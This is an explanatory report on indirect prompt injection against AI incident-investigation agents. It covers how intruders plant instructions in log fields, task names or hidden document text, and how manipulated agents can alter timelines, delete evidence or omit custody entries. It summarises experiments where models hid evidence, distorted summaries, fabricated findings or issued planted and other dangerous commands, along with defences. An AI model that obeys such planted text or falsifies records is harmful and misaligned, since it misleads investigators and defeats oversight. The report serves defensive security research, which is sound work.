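# Tampering with the Incident Record by a Manipulated Investigation Agent

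## Investigation agents and the record they keep

An investigation agent is a language model that calls tools to collect and interpret evidence of a security incident and write up the case. Much of the evidence it reads is text that the intruder produced, such as file names, the addresses of web requests, or usernames tried at a login page. If that text contains instructions and the agent follows them, it can alter the defender's account of the break-in, provided it has permission to write to the case. It may move an event in the timeline, label an attack harmless, delete an item of evidence, or leave out the entry that shows who handled that item. Everyone who later relies on the case then works from a false account.

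### What incident responders do

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security law or policy. Examples include ransomware and the theft of an administrator's password. Incident handlers verify that an incident has happened, then collect and analyse evidence, limit the damage, look for the root cause and restore operations. A decade or so ago this usually took a day or two, but NIST now expects recovery to take weeks or months in many cases. The people involved may include outside contractors, cloud providers and lawyers, and anyone who joins partway through depends on the record to know what happened earlier.

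The main analytical task in an investigation is to reconstruct what happened, in what order, and on which machines. The documentation of Velociraptor (2024), an open-source forensic tool, describes the simplest form of this reconstruction as a spreadsheet of events and timestamps that the investigator keeps by hand and sorts by time. The events come from forensic traces and from other sources such as interviews or security video. NIST also asks responders to document their own actions, in a paper logbook or through automatic session logging, and to preserve the integrity and provenance of those notes. An incident record therefore covers both what the intruder did and what the investigators did, and an agent can write to both parts.

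### The agent and its tools

An agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a program that runs the two in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request to call one of them with certain inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input text, and the model then outputs its next request. The loop ends when the model produces a report or cannot go further. Instructions, tool results and the model's earlier output are all part of the same input text.

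Many of these systems connect model and tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) explains that developers previously had to write custom code to connect each application to a model. With MCP, a software vendor builds one "server" that exposes its product's functions, and any compatible AI application can call them. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application that contains the model the "host". The host opens a separate client for each server, keeps the full conversation, and enforces security policy and user consent. Servers receive only the information they need. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that a case-management server asked to close a case does not receive the log line that led the model to make the request.

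Protocol SIFT is one such system. It uses the SIFT Workstation, a collection of forensic tools from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Rob T. Lee, who built the original workstation, explains in *Introducing Protocol SIFT* that Anthropic's agent Claude Code runs in the workstation's terminal and reaches more than 200 forensic tools through MCP. Lee demonstrated the system at the RSAC 2026 security conference. According to the SANS Institute (2026), he typed "find evil" and had a complete analysis of a machine's C drive 14 minutes and 27 seconds later. SANS's press release estimates that the same work would take a week or longer by hand, while Lee's keynote abstract gives three days and a later SANS Institute page gives one day. The agent is much faster by any of these estimates, but the time does not measure how many of its findings were right.

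In one of Lee's examples, an analyst asks the agent to find hidden processes in a copy of a computer's memory. The agent identifies the operating system and runs two tools that list processes by different methods. One process appears in only one of the lists, which is a classic sign of concealment. The agent then looks for network connections from that process, finds injected code and extracts the program for further study. If a command fails, the agent reads the error and tries another approach. Lee puts the job at 12 minutes, compared with 90 for an analyst typing each command.

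Protocol SIFT's rules require established forensic tools to generate the evidence, while the model chooses the tools and interprets their output. The model may not summarise raw bytes. Even so, SANS admitted at the launch of its follow-up competition, Find Evil!, that the system hallucinates more than the team would like. Lee's introduction advertises "court-admissible evidence", but the SANS Institute describes Protocol SIFT as an experiment that has not been validated for forensic soundness and is not admissible in court. The Institute's description is the one to rely on. SANS leaves validation, interpretation and reporting to the human investigator.

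### The five layers of the incident record

The incident record is everything a team keeps about an incident. Its layers differ in who writes them and how easily someone can change them.

**Source logs** come from operating systems, web servers, firewalls, and cloud services. Detection software reads them continuously, analysts search them, and most later findings are based on them. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can often edit or erase the logs it stores. NIST recommends constantly transferring log data to a small number of log servers, mainly so that teams can correlate events. This also keeps a copy out of the intruder's immediate reach. Central log systems usually let analysts search events but not edit individual ones, though administrators can still shorten retention periods or delete whole collections.

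**Collected evidence** is the material that responders or their collection tools copy for the case, such as a disk image, a memory capture, a suspicious program or an export of logs. Forensic examiners work from these copies, as do the police and the courts in serious cases. The copies are ordinary files, so anyone with write access to the folder can change or delete them. Examiners commonly record a hash of each file at collection, which is a short fingerprint that no longer matches if a single byte of the file changes. They also open evidence in read-only mode, which the SANS Institute required of agents in its competition.

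The **custody log** lists who collected, opened, copied or moved each item of evidence, and when. Responders or an evidence custodian traditionally fill it in by hand, on a form or in a spreadsheet, and lawyers and opposing experts use it to test whether an item is what the team claims it is. A spreadsheet is easy to edit, and a missing entry is even harder to notice than an altered one because nothing marks where it should be. Many cases have no formal custody log. NIST accepts this because most malware incidents never lead to a prosecution, but it still counts the collected data as evidence.

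The **case record** contains the investigation's working notes, timeline, labels and findings. Analysts, automated playbooks (scripted response procedures) and now agents all add to it. The next shift reads it, as do the managers who decide whether to shut down a system and the staff who notify customers and regulators. Products deliberately make the record editable because early findings are often wrong and need correcting. In Timesketch, an open-source tool for collaborative timeline analysis, investigators add comments, tags, stars and other annotations to the raw data.

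The **agent activity log** lists the agent's tool calls, with their inputs and results. The program that runs the agent normally writes the log, and a reviewer uses it to check the agent's report against what the tools returned. Protocol SIFT logs the model version, the prompt, the exact tool and the raw output. Lee expects such a log to show a court what the system did and why. It is better suited to showing what the system did, because the program can record tool calls directly, while the reasons come from the model's own text. An agent with a command line can change the log if it is stored as an ordinary file that the agent's account can write to.

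### What current products let an agent write

Three vendors document MCP tools that act on live cases. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* covers its security operations platform, and CrowdStrike's *Case Management* covers the Falcon platform. StrangeBee makes TheHive, a case-management system whose MCP server was in beta in January 2026 and reached general release later that year.

| Product | What an agent can change | Documented limits |
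|---|---|---|
| Google Security Operations (Google Cloud) | Case title, description, priority, stage, assignee and tags; comments; the priority and status of alerts; closure of one or many cases | The general update tool cannot close a case. The alert tool cannot close the last open alert. Both require a separate closing tool. |
| Falcon (CrowdStrike) | New cases; case status, assignee and description; tags; alerts and events that it attaches as evidence | The list of case tools includes none for deleting evidence or cases. |
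| TheHive (StrangeBee) | Cases and observables (items such as addresses or file hashes); merging of duplicate cases; automated analysis and response actions | Read-only until the customer allows writing. Destructive actions need confirmation. |

An agent can change the case record in all three once a customer grants it write access. Most of these changes are routine, which makes a harmful one hard to pick out. One normal use, according to Google Cloud, is a playbook that closes an alert as not malicious after automated analysis, without human review. Google Cloud also recommends case comments as a source for audit trails, although one of its tools lets an agent add comments. Beyond the named case tools, its platform has a general-purpose tool that lets an agent take any action the customer's connected products offer, from blocking an address to opening a ticket in another system.

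Falcon's tools are more limited, but an agent can mislead without deleting evidence, by rewriting a description or removing a tag that marks a case for escalation. StrangeBee's demonstration shows a milder form of the same problem. The assistant ran 14 analysis tools on one suspicious address and stored a summary in the item's description. All 14 reports remained available, but the feature is meant to save analysts from having to read them.

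StrangeBee tags user-generated fields so that a model can distinguish case data from instructions. Before each release, it also plants hidden instructions in test cases, including orders to delete evidence. A model passes only if it both ignores the instruction and warns the analyst. Resistance varies between models, so StrangeBee recommends six by name. It states that these measures reduce the risk of manipulation but don't eliminate it.

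### Instructions hidden in evidence

Those tests address indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in data it reads. The person running the agent did not write these instructions and may never see them. The loop described above creates this weakness because log entries reach the model in the same stream of text as the analyst's request, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which text to obey and which to examine.

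Security logs are an unusually easy place to hide such text. A web browser identifies itself with a line called the "user agent", and the sender can put anything in it. A server that records failed logins may store whatever the visitor typed as a username. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) also list web addresses, request bodies and the domain names that a machine looks up. An intruder who has broken into a machine can also hide text in the names of files and scheduled tasks there.

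An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or document has to hope that the victim's assistant will open it. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a log removes this obstacle, because the defender's systems record hostile traffic by design. A single request can carry both the attack and the instruction to ignore it, and the sender doesn't need a password or access to the internal network. The defender can't simply discard the suspicious text, because an odd user agent string may be the best clue to which tool the intruder used.

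Pandey and Bhujang tested a model that labelled and summarised log entries and recommended responses, and some of their planted text changed its output (a later section gives the rates). The model had no tools, so the experiment tested its judgments but not whether an agent would record bad ones in a case. *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a 2026 Black Hat Asia talk, is closer to an investigation setting. It reports that instructions in logs and scheduled tasks can manipulate forensic agents into hiding activity, misleading the investigator or helping with further attacks. The talk gives Velociraptor's MCP integration and Timesketch's AI summaries as examples of tools now in use, but treats the weakness as common to any forensic tool connected to an autonomous agent.

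### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate permissions because someone without them induced it to do so. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system opened the file because the compiler's licence was valid, and the compiler overwrote the billing data with debugging output.

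Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from the customer and another from the company, and it had no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. He found no faulty line of code, since the code that wrote the output had been correct until the staff added the licence. A rule against writing to that directory would have blocked legitimate requests, and a list of forbidden names would have needed an update with every new sensitive file.

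In an investigation, the agent corresponds to the compiler, its write access to the case system to the licence, the intruder's text to the customer's file name, and the case record to the billing file. StrangeBee's *TheHive MCP Server* says that the server stays within the permissions of the configured user account. That is useful, but it does not prevent this failure, since Tymshare's compiler also stayed within its permissions.

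The comparison is imperfect, mostly in ways that make the agent's position worse. Tymshare's customer was entitled to run the compiler and typed the name into a field meant for file names, whereas the intruder has no right to use the agent, and the instruction can arrive in any field of any log. Hardy could in principle have examined every point at which the compiler wrote a file, but anything a language model has read may influence any later tool call, so there is no short list of places to inspect.

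Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one token for its statistics file and use the customer's token for the debugging output, so a customer without a token for the billing file could not direct anything there. An agent could similarly have permission to add comments to one case but not to close others, though it could still add a false comment to that case.

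## What counts as tampering with an incident record

Tampering with an incident record is a change or omission that leaves a later investigator unable to recover what the team observed, when it happened, or who handled the evidence. Someone without the right to make the change must also have caused it, even if they didn't write the entry themselves. An intruder who steers an investigation agent into deleting a sign-in from the timeline has tampered with the record, even though the agent used valid permissions.

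The definition includes omissions because an agent can do as much damage by failing to record an action. If it copies a computer's memory and makes no entry in the custody log, nobody can later tell from the log who made the copy.

The test applies to each layer of the record separately. If an agent changes a time in the case record, an investigator may still be able to correct it from the source log. But many readers see only the case record, and the source log may expire before anyone compares the two. If, however, the case system itself keeps the old time beside the new one, with the author and date of the edit, the investigator can recover the original from the same layer, and the attempt to tamper has failed.

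### Four properties of a record

Investigators need digital evidence to be reliable, accurate and complete, according to Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016), in *Anti-forensics*, a classification of 308 tools that can obstruct forensic work. In an incident record, "reliable" covers several different things, and a safeguard for one of them may do nothing for the others. It helps to separate four properties:

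- **Integrity:** every entry still reads as its author wrote it.
- **Completeness:** there is an entry for everything that the team observed or did and that its rules required it to record.
- **Attribution:** each entry names the person or program that wrote it, and the custody log names everyone who handled each item.
- **Truth:** the entries match what happened, both on the machines and in the investigation.

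Each of these can fail while the others hold. If an analyst misreads a log and writes down the wrong address, the entry is false, but it will pass every later integrity check because nobody has altered it. Deleting an entry makes the record incomplete, though the remaining entries are still unaltered and true. An agent that works through an analyst's account may record an accurate finding under the analyst's name instead of its own.

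In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) design a custody log for software that classifies network traffic, relying on the difference between integrity and attribution. Traditional custody paperwork cannot prove that an item is unchanged. Linked cryptographic fingerprints can reveal a change, but identifying who made it requires digital signatures. Vela and Pellicer also fingerprint the classifier itself, so that an investigator can trace a result to the exact model that produced it. Investigation agents create the same need, because an entry signed "agent" does not identify the model that wrote it or the instructions that model had.

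Standard vocabularies are less precise than the terms used here. VERIS, a set of terms for describing security incidents, places log tampering under integrity. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1685.005 Clear Windows Event Logs* applies the term "log tampering" to clearing the log in which a Windows computer records its activity. Under this report's definitions, clearing a log mainly destroys its completeness, because any surviving entries are unchanged.

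### An invented case and five ways to tamper with it

Suppose an intruder has the password to an employee's account, jlee.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:02 | jlee signs in from an unfamiliar address |
| 3 March, 09:40 | A scheduled task, which runs a program automatically, appears on workstation WS-14 |
| 3 March, 11:15 | jlee signs in to file server FS-2 |
| 5 March, 02:10 | 12 GB of data leaves FS-2 |
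| 6 March, 08:30 | An alert opens the case |

An analyst enters these events in the timeline and adds a note attributing the first sign-in, the task and the FS-2 sign-in to one intruder. An investigation agent then copies WS-14's memory into an image file and continues the investigation. The agent can write to both the case record and the custody log, and neither keeps earlier versions of an entry. Text that the intruder planted could steer the agent into any of five kinds of tampering.

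| What the agent does | What it breaks | What remains sound |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the first sign-in to 5 March, 02:00 | Integrity and truth | The entry still exists and names the right account |
| Deletes the FS-2 sign-in | Completeness | Every remaining entry is unaltered and true |
| Labels the task a vendor update | Truth | No earlier entry has changed |
| Rewrites the analyst's note under the analyst's name | Integrity and attribution, and truth if the new text is false | The events in the timeline |
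| Makes no custody entry for WS-14's memory image | Completeness and attribution | The image itself |

Moving the first sign-in cuts the apparent time between break-in and theft from about 41 hours to ten minutes. It also puts the task and the FS-2 sign-in before the intruder's apparent arrival, so both look like jlee's ordinary work. Deleting the FS-2 sign-in adds no false statement to the record, but it removes the sign-in that would explain how the server lost 12 GB.

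The label is a new entry, so comparing the case record with an earlier copy would show an addition but no change to existing entries. It counts as tampering because the agent writes only "vendor update" and leaves out which program the task runs and which account created it, so a reader of the case record cannot tell what the agent found.

If the agent only removes the link between the three events, every sentence in the rewritten note may be true, but readers will still take the note for the analyst's judgement. Unlike the other four, the custody entry was never written, so the team has no earlier version to restore. The memory image may be genuine, but the custody log cannot show who made the image or who has had it since.

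Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh (2026), in *Reasoning about artefact tampering*, give a more exact description of deletion. They start with the set of digital traces that an investigator can examine. If *A* is that set before some action *X*, and *A′* is the set afterwards, then the traces that *X* leaves are

δ*X* = *A′* − *A*

An action *X* is invisible if δ*X*, the set of traces it leaves, is empty. For example, if an electronic door lock logs when someone unlocks the door but not when someone swings the open door, then swinging the door is invisible. An act of destruction *T* is complete if it removes every trace in δ*X*, and incomplete if some survive. *T* is itself visible if it leaves traces of its own, and invisible otherwise. An investigator cannot recognise destruction that is both complete and invisible. In every other case, *T* has left a trace, part of δ*X* remains, or both.

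In the invented case, jlee's sign-in to FS-2 leaves an event in the server's log and, once the analyst has entered it, a line in the timeline. An agent that deletes only the timeline entry destroys only one of these two traces. If the agent activity log also records the tool call that made the deletion, an investigator has two chances to notice it, provided that someone compares the layers. The missing custody entry is not destruction under this definition, because copying WS-14's memory left no trace in the custody log to remove.

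### Whether anti-forensics requires intent

Anti-forensics covers any act meant to make evidence of an intrusion missing, false, unusable or doubtful. The intruder in the invented case has that purpose, but the agent has no such purpose of its own, just as Hardy's compiler had no reason to spoil the billing file. The standard definitions differ in how well they fit this situation.

Harris (2006) set out to standardise the term. *SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026) quotes the resulting definition as "any attempts to compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence to the forensics process". This definition requires intent, because an attempt requires someone who is trying, but it doesn't require that person to succeed or to touch the evidence. An intruder who plants instructions in a log has therefore made an attempt even if no agent ever reads them. If an agent does follow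 them and edits the record, its edit is not by itself an attempt.

Harris also divided anti-forensics into destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its sources and counterfeiting it. Most of the five acts of tampering fit easily into these categories. Deleting the FS-2 sign-in is destruction, moving the first sign-in is counterfeiting, and failing to make the custody entry is closest to eliminating a source.

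A year later, Garfinkel, in *Anti-Forensics*, called the subject "a growing collection of tools and techniques that frustrate forensic tools, investigations and investigators". This definition covers effects and does not mention intent, so it includes a manipulated agent but also a forensic program that simply works badly. Garfinkel does bring in intent by listing the goals of anti-forensics, which include avoiding detection, wasting an examiner's time, casting doubt on a report, and subverting a forensic tool so that it attacks the organisation running it. Garfinkel's examples of this last goal relied on programming errors, such as a network analysis program that could be made to run an attacker's code because it did not check its input properly. Steering an investigation agent achieves the same goal without such an error.

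Conlan and colleagues define anti-forensics as attempts to change, block or otherwise disturb an investigation that follows sound forensic methods. They include tools whose makers had no such aim, such as encryption and virtual private networks, because someone can use them with malicious intent. Of the three definitions, this one fits the agent best. A vendor built the agent to help investigators and the defender runs it, but the intruder uses it to make one edit.

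Schneider and colleagues reviewed 123 publications on anti-forensics, which they selected using Conlan's definition. They concluded that a method counts as anti-forensic only if it is intentionally used for that purpose, because technologies are neutral in themselves. The formula from Neale and colleagues has no term for purpose, so it is easier to apply to a damaged computer, where the investigator can see the effects but not the motive. However, a routine deletion of old logs can satisfy the formula just as well as a deletion by an intruder.

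The definition of tampering used here requires intent from the intruder but not from the agent. A team has to connect the edit to someone who had no right to cause it, but does not have to show that the agent meant to falsify the case, which nobody could establish. Making that connection can be difficult, because finding planted text in a log does not prove that the text caused a later edit.

### Log wiping, mistakes and lawful changes

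Intruders removed evidence long before anyone used investigation agents. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, describes two ways they do this. The entry *Indicator Removal* (2017, revised May 2026) covers deleting or altering selected traces while leaving enough data for the system to look normal. *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) covers clearing Windows event logs and lists dozens of groups and malicious programs that have done so.

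Log clearing was part of Indicator Removal until MITRE ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026). Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that the split depends on whether the adversary intends to avoid detection or to disable a defence. By that criterion, most of the five tamperings resemble Indicator Removal, since they change one entry and leave a case that looks normal.

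Direct wiping also damages the incident record, because source logs are one of its layers. But the intruder does it with their own access to a machine, usually before responders arrive, and the team can still record the result accurately. If the intruder clears FS-2's log, the team can correctly note in the case record that the log held nothing for 3 March when they collected it. A manipulated agent uses a login the team trusts to change the team's own account of the incident after collection.

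The usual countermeasures therefore work poorly here. ATT&CK recommends forwarding events to a remote store, which protects the source logs but not the timeline the team builds from them. It also recommends watching for deletions that follow suspicious program activity or a gain in privileges, but an agent can edit a case through its ordinary tools without producing either signal.

A hallucinated finding is a false statement that a model generates without support in its evidence and without anyone steering it. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem, which it calls "illusion", among the limitations of using language models in forensics. If the agent labelled the WS-14 task a vendor update by mistake, the case record would look exactly as it does after the attack. To tell the two apart, the team has to examine what the agent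 read before it wrote the label. If someone planted text in the evidence, that text may still be there and can affect the next agent that opens it.

A wrong conclusion is less damaging when the record is intact. Suppose an analyst reads correct records of all five events and decides that the real jlee stole the data. The decision may have serious consequences for jlee, but the next investigator can start from the same entries and reach a different answer. The same applies if planted text leads an agent to a false conclusion, as long as the agent records its findings as well as its conclusion. Pandey and Bhujang's experiment measured this kind of manipulation, in which the intruder distorts a judgement but leaves the evidence needed to correct it.

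People also change records for good reasons. If a server's clock was four minutes slow, someone should correct the times in the timeline. A proper correction keeps the old value and adds the new one, the reason, the author and the date, so a later investigator loses no information.

Expiry is harder to classify because it does destroy information. If an organisation deletes source logs after 90 days, an investigator who arrives on day 91 cannot recover the events from them. But the organisation had the right to delete the logs, and its written retention rule explains the gap. If planted text led an agent to shorten the retention period to 30 days, the same automatic deletion would be tampering.

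### Hard cases

Suppose an agent summarises the five events and leaves out the FS-2 sign-in. If the full timeline remains in the case, a reader can recover the event, and the summary is only misleading. If the summary replaces the timeline, the case record loses the event, which is tampering if the intruder's text caused the omission. A summary of a source log that nobody has copied into the case is harder to judge. An investigator can recover the missing line until the log expires, so how serious the omission is depends partly on how long the organisation keeps its logs.

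**A time-zone fix that overwrites the original.** Computers often record times in different zones, and investigators convert them so that events sort correctly. Suppose someone wrongly believes that FS-2's clock is two hours ahead of the others and subtracts two hours from its entries. The FS-2 sign-in moves from 11:15 to 09:15, which puts it before the task appeared on WS-14. Anyone can undo the mistake if the timeline also shows the original time. But if the new time overwrites the old one without a note, a later investigator can't tell whether 09:15 came from the server or from an editor. A correct conversion that overwrites the original causes the same problem. An honest fix of this kind damages the record's integrity but isn't tampering, though the same fix would be tampering if planted text had prompted it.

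**Merged duplicates.** If two sensors report jlee's first sign-in, one timeline entry is enough as long as it cites both. If it cites only one, later investigators can't tell that two independent sensors agreed. An agent could also merge the 09:02 and 11:15 sign-ins as duplicates because both involve jlee. The merged entry might contain nothing false, but the FS-2 sign-in would be missing, just as if the agent had deleted it. Whether that loss counts as tampering then depends on whether the intruder caused it.

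**A misled agent may record a falsehood in good faith.** Suppose the intruder hides no instructions but names the task on WS-14 after a well-known software updater. The agent labels it a vendor update, as a hurried analyst might. If the entry also gives the task's name and the program it runs, a later investigator can check the program and discover the deception. The evidence is counterfeit, in Harris's terms, but the record describes it accurately. If the entry contains only the label, the deception has kept the actual observation out of the case record, which is tampering. The same distinction applies if a hidden instruction produced the label, and in both cases it doesn't matter whether the model in some sense believed what it wrote.

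## How text planted in evidence can lead an agent to change the record

An intruder's text can damage the incident record through an investigation agent if four things are true:

1. The agent reads text that the intruder wrote.
2. The text can change what the agent reports or does.
3. The agent has permission to write to the record.
4. The record accepts the change without keeping the earlier state.

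Several experiments show that planted text reaches agents and can steer them. An agent's permission to change the record depends on how each customer sets up its tools, though the case-management products described earlier all allow some writing. There is much less evidence on whether a record keeps what an agent overwrites, and no published experiment appears to test all four conditions together on a case record.

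### How the intruder's text reaches the agent

Logs record hostile traffic by design, but planted text may not reach the model intact, because log systems shorten long fields, reformat text and sometimes split it up. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a test of one length limit. Online documentation listed a 20-character maximum for Windows usernames, but when a security consultant entered 120 characters as the username in a failed login and another 120 as the domain, Windows logged all 240.

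Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference in August 2026, examined the same question inside a large company. Seymour catalogued the attacker-written fields that make it into a working log system, then tested whether text in each field reached the agents there and influenced their behavior. The abstract lists suppressed detections and attacker-directed tool calls among the possible effects but gives no rates.

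The intruder needs very little access. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied agents that read logs and error reports to diagnose faults in computer systems. Their automated attack sends faulty requests to a public website, because error messages often include what the visitor sent. The attacker has no account on the system and does not know which model the company uses or whether a person reviews its output.

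Planting text is even easier on a seized computer or phone, because its owner may have controlled nearly everything on it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) points out that the examiner and the model may also see different things in the same file. White text on a white page is invisible to a person, but text-extraction software will pass it to the model with the rest. A reviewer who opens the original document to check an agent's finding may therefore see no reason to doubt it. The paper adds that a commercial forensic product has the same built-in prompts for every customer, so an intruder who guesses which product will be used can study it in advance.

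Planted text has no effect if the agent never opens the item that contains it. An agent that only checks sign-ins to a file server will not read a scheduled task on a workstation. But an intruder can put the same text in many places with almost no effort.

### Hiding evidence from a forensic agent

Nakajima, an incident responder at NTT DATA, ran the test that most resembles an ordinary break-in investigation and presented it in the Black Hat Asia talk mentioned earlier. An agent used Velociraptor through MCP to examine a compromised Windows computer. One of the computer's scheduled tasks contained an instruction for the agent to report no threat, in text that imitated the structure of Velociraptor's output. Nakajima wrote four versions of the analyst's request, from a strict form to a casual question, and gave each version to four models 50 times, for 800 trials. The table shows how often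 the planted text hid the evidence.

| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict JSON | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| Casual question | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

The analyst's wording mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Qwen3-235B never hid the evidence when the analyst asked for JSON, a format in which the agent fills in named fields, but hid it almost every time otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in a third of the brief reviews and in none of the casual trials, so casual wording was not always the worst.

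According to Nakajima's slides, strict JSON cut the success rate to about 0% across all models, but in the slides' own table, gpt-oss-120B still hid the evidence in 6 of 50 trials (12%). Where there were no successes in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

The strict request differed from the others in more than its format. It told the agent to look for elevated privileges, odd file paths and programs set to survive a restart, while the casual version asked for a one-sentence impression. It also included a completed example of the JSON, with a verdict of "suspicious" and a program with the same file name as the one in the planted task. A model that copied the example could have appeared to resist the attack. The experiment is good evidence that a detailed request helps, but it can't show how much of the improvement came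 from JSON.

Nakajima also demonstrated two other kinds of attack without measuring their success rates. In the first, planted text led the agent to call a legitimate browser-update task malicious and make up reasons for it. In the second, the agent used Velociraptor to run the attacker's program, reach a second computer and send data out. Velociraptor's restricted "investigator" role blocks the commands used in the second kind of attack, but it does not stop the agent from hiding evidence or calling a harmless task malicious, because the agent needs no special permission to report a false finding.

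### Steering labels, summaries and recommendations

Pandey and Bhujang measured more kinds of output, though with only one model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. For each test they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in the malicious ones. The model then labelled the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence on each task, which makes 48 combinations. The table shows the most successful kind of text in each case. "Constrained output" means the model had to choose from fixed labels or prepared sentences, and its prompt marked log fields as untrusted.

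| Task | No defence | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling an entry | 68% | 33% |
| Summarising | 96% | 38% |
| Recommending a response | 39% | 20% |

A blunt order to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. False claims of authority were the most effective way to change labels, and text that imitated the structure of the log was the most effective way to distort summaries. The model usually distorted a summary by leaving the attack out, describing it mildly or concluding that nobody needed to act. It rarely called an attack benign outright, so a program that checks a case for wrong "benign" labels would miss nearly all of these summaries.

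Summaries are probably easier to distort because the model has to decide what to mention, and leaving something out can mislead readers even if every statement is true. This is a serious weakness in an incident record because people often read the summary instead of the log.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found higher rates with a larger collection of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. Without defences, the text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three models, and 88.2% at most. It still worked 76.4% of the time when they spread it over several entries to get past filters that examine one entry at a time. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output together reduced the success rate to 8.4%. The average is not a rate for false findings alone, because the attacks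 had four aims: concealing activity, raising false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output.

These rates also don't show whether a model will falsify a particular fact, such as the address an attack came from. LevelBlue published one example of this from each of three models. All three summaries gave a false source address, and one also replaced the name of the computer involved with that of a payroll workstation. The logs kept the correct values, but if an agent had copied the summary naming the payroll workstation into a timeline, an analyst who relied on the timeline would have started with the wrong computer.

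### Structured output and filtering as defences

Nakajima recommends strict output, minimal permissions and human review as defences. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, constraining the output helped on average but not in every case. Averaged over all tasks and all kinds of planted text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% when the prompt marked log fields as untrusted, and to 11.8% when they also constrained the output. But for false claims of authority in the labelling task, marking the fields cut the rate from 68% to 15%, and adding the output constraint raised it to 33%. With 120 malicious entries per test, an increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

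Pandey and Bhujang's explanation is that the constraint applies only after the model has read the planted text. If the text has already inclined the model towards "benign", a fixed list of labels controls only the format of the wrong answer. They suggest also requiring the model to cite the specific log fields that support any benign judgement, which would at least give a reviewer something to check.

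Structured output does even less to prevent harmful edits, because tool calls are already structured. To close a case or change a label, the agent fills in fields that the tool defines. If planted text leads it to enter the wrong case number or label, the request is still valid.

Teams can also filter out suspicious text before the model reads it. Pasquini and colleagues built such a defence for agents that diagnose faults, and it blocked their attacks without making the agents less useful. It works because text from website visitors seldom matters to finding out why a server crashed. In a break-in investigation, however, that text may be the main evidence. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *StateFence*, design their system around this conflict. A string that should be filtered out before the agent writes a summary may also be an address or domain name that the agent needs to extract for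 the case. Their system therefore filters text for summaries but keeps a separate list of possible indicators, each linked to its source.

Filters miss a lot of planted text. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 harmful texts in realistic cloud logs and ran commercial filters over them. Microsoft's filter caught one, Google's caught none, and Amazon's did not inspect the results of tool calls. The filters did detect the same texts outside the logs, so the surrounding log entries seem to have hidden them.

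### From planted text to an authorised change

Planted text can steer an agent's conclusions, but it changes something only if the agent also acts on it through a tool that can make changes. Shah's main experiment tested this with agents that read cloud logs to find faults and can run commands to fix them. Each of eight models was given each of the 32 harmful texts five times under each of three prompts, for 160 trials per model per prompt. Shah's software intercepted every command, so none ran. The table gives results for the standard prompt, which allowed the agent to fix problems, and for a version that told it only to report.

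| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs | Planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
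| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in almost a fifth of the trials with planted text and in none of those with harmless logs. It flagged the planted text in 72% of the trials, so a model can recognise an attack and still behave differently because of it. By contrast, Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often when nobody had planted anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the most obviously malicious part of a command and tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system if Shah's software had let it through.

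Telling the agent only to report was a good defence for every model except Llama. But an investigation agent that keeps the case up to date can't follow an order to change nothing, so it has the harder task of distinguishing proper edits from improper ones.

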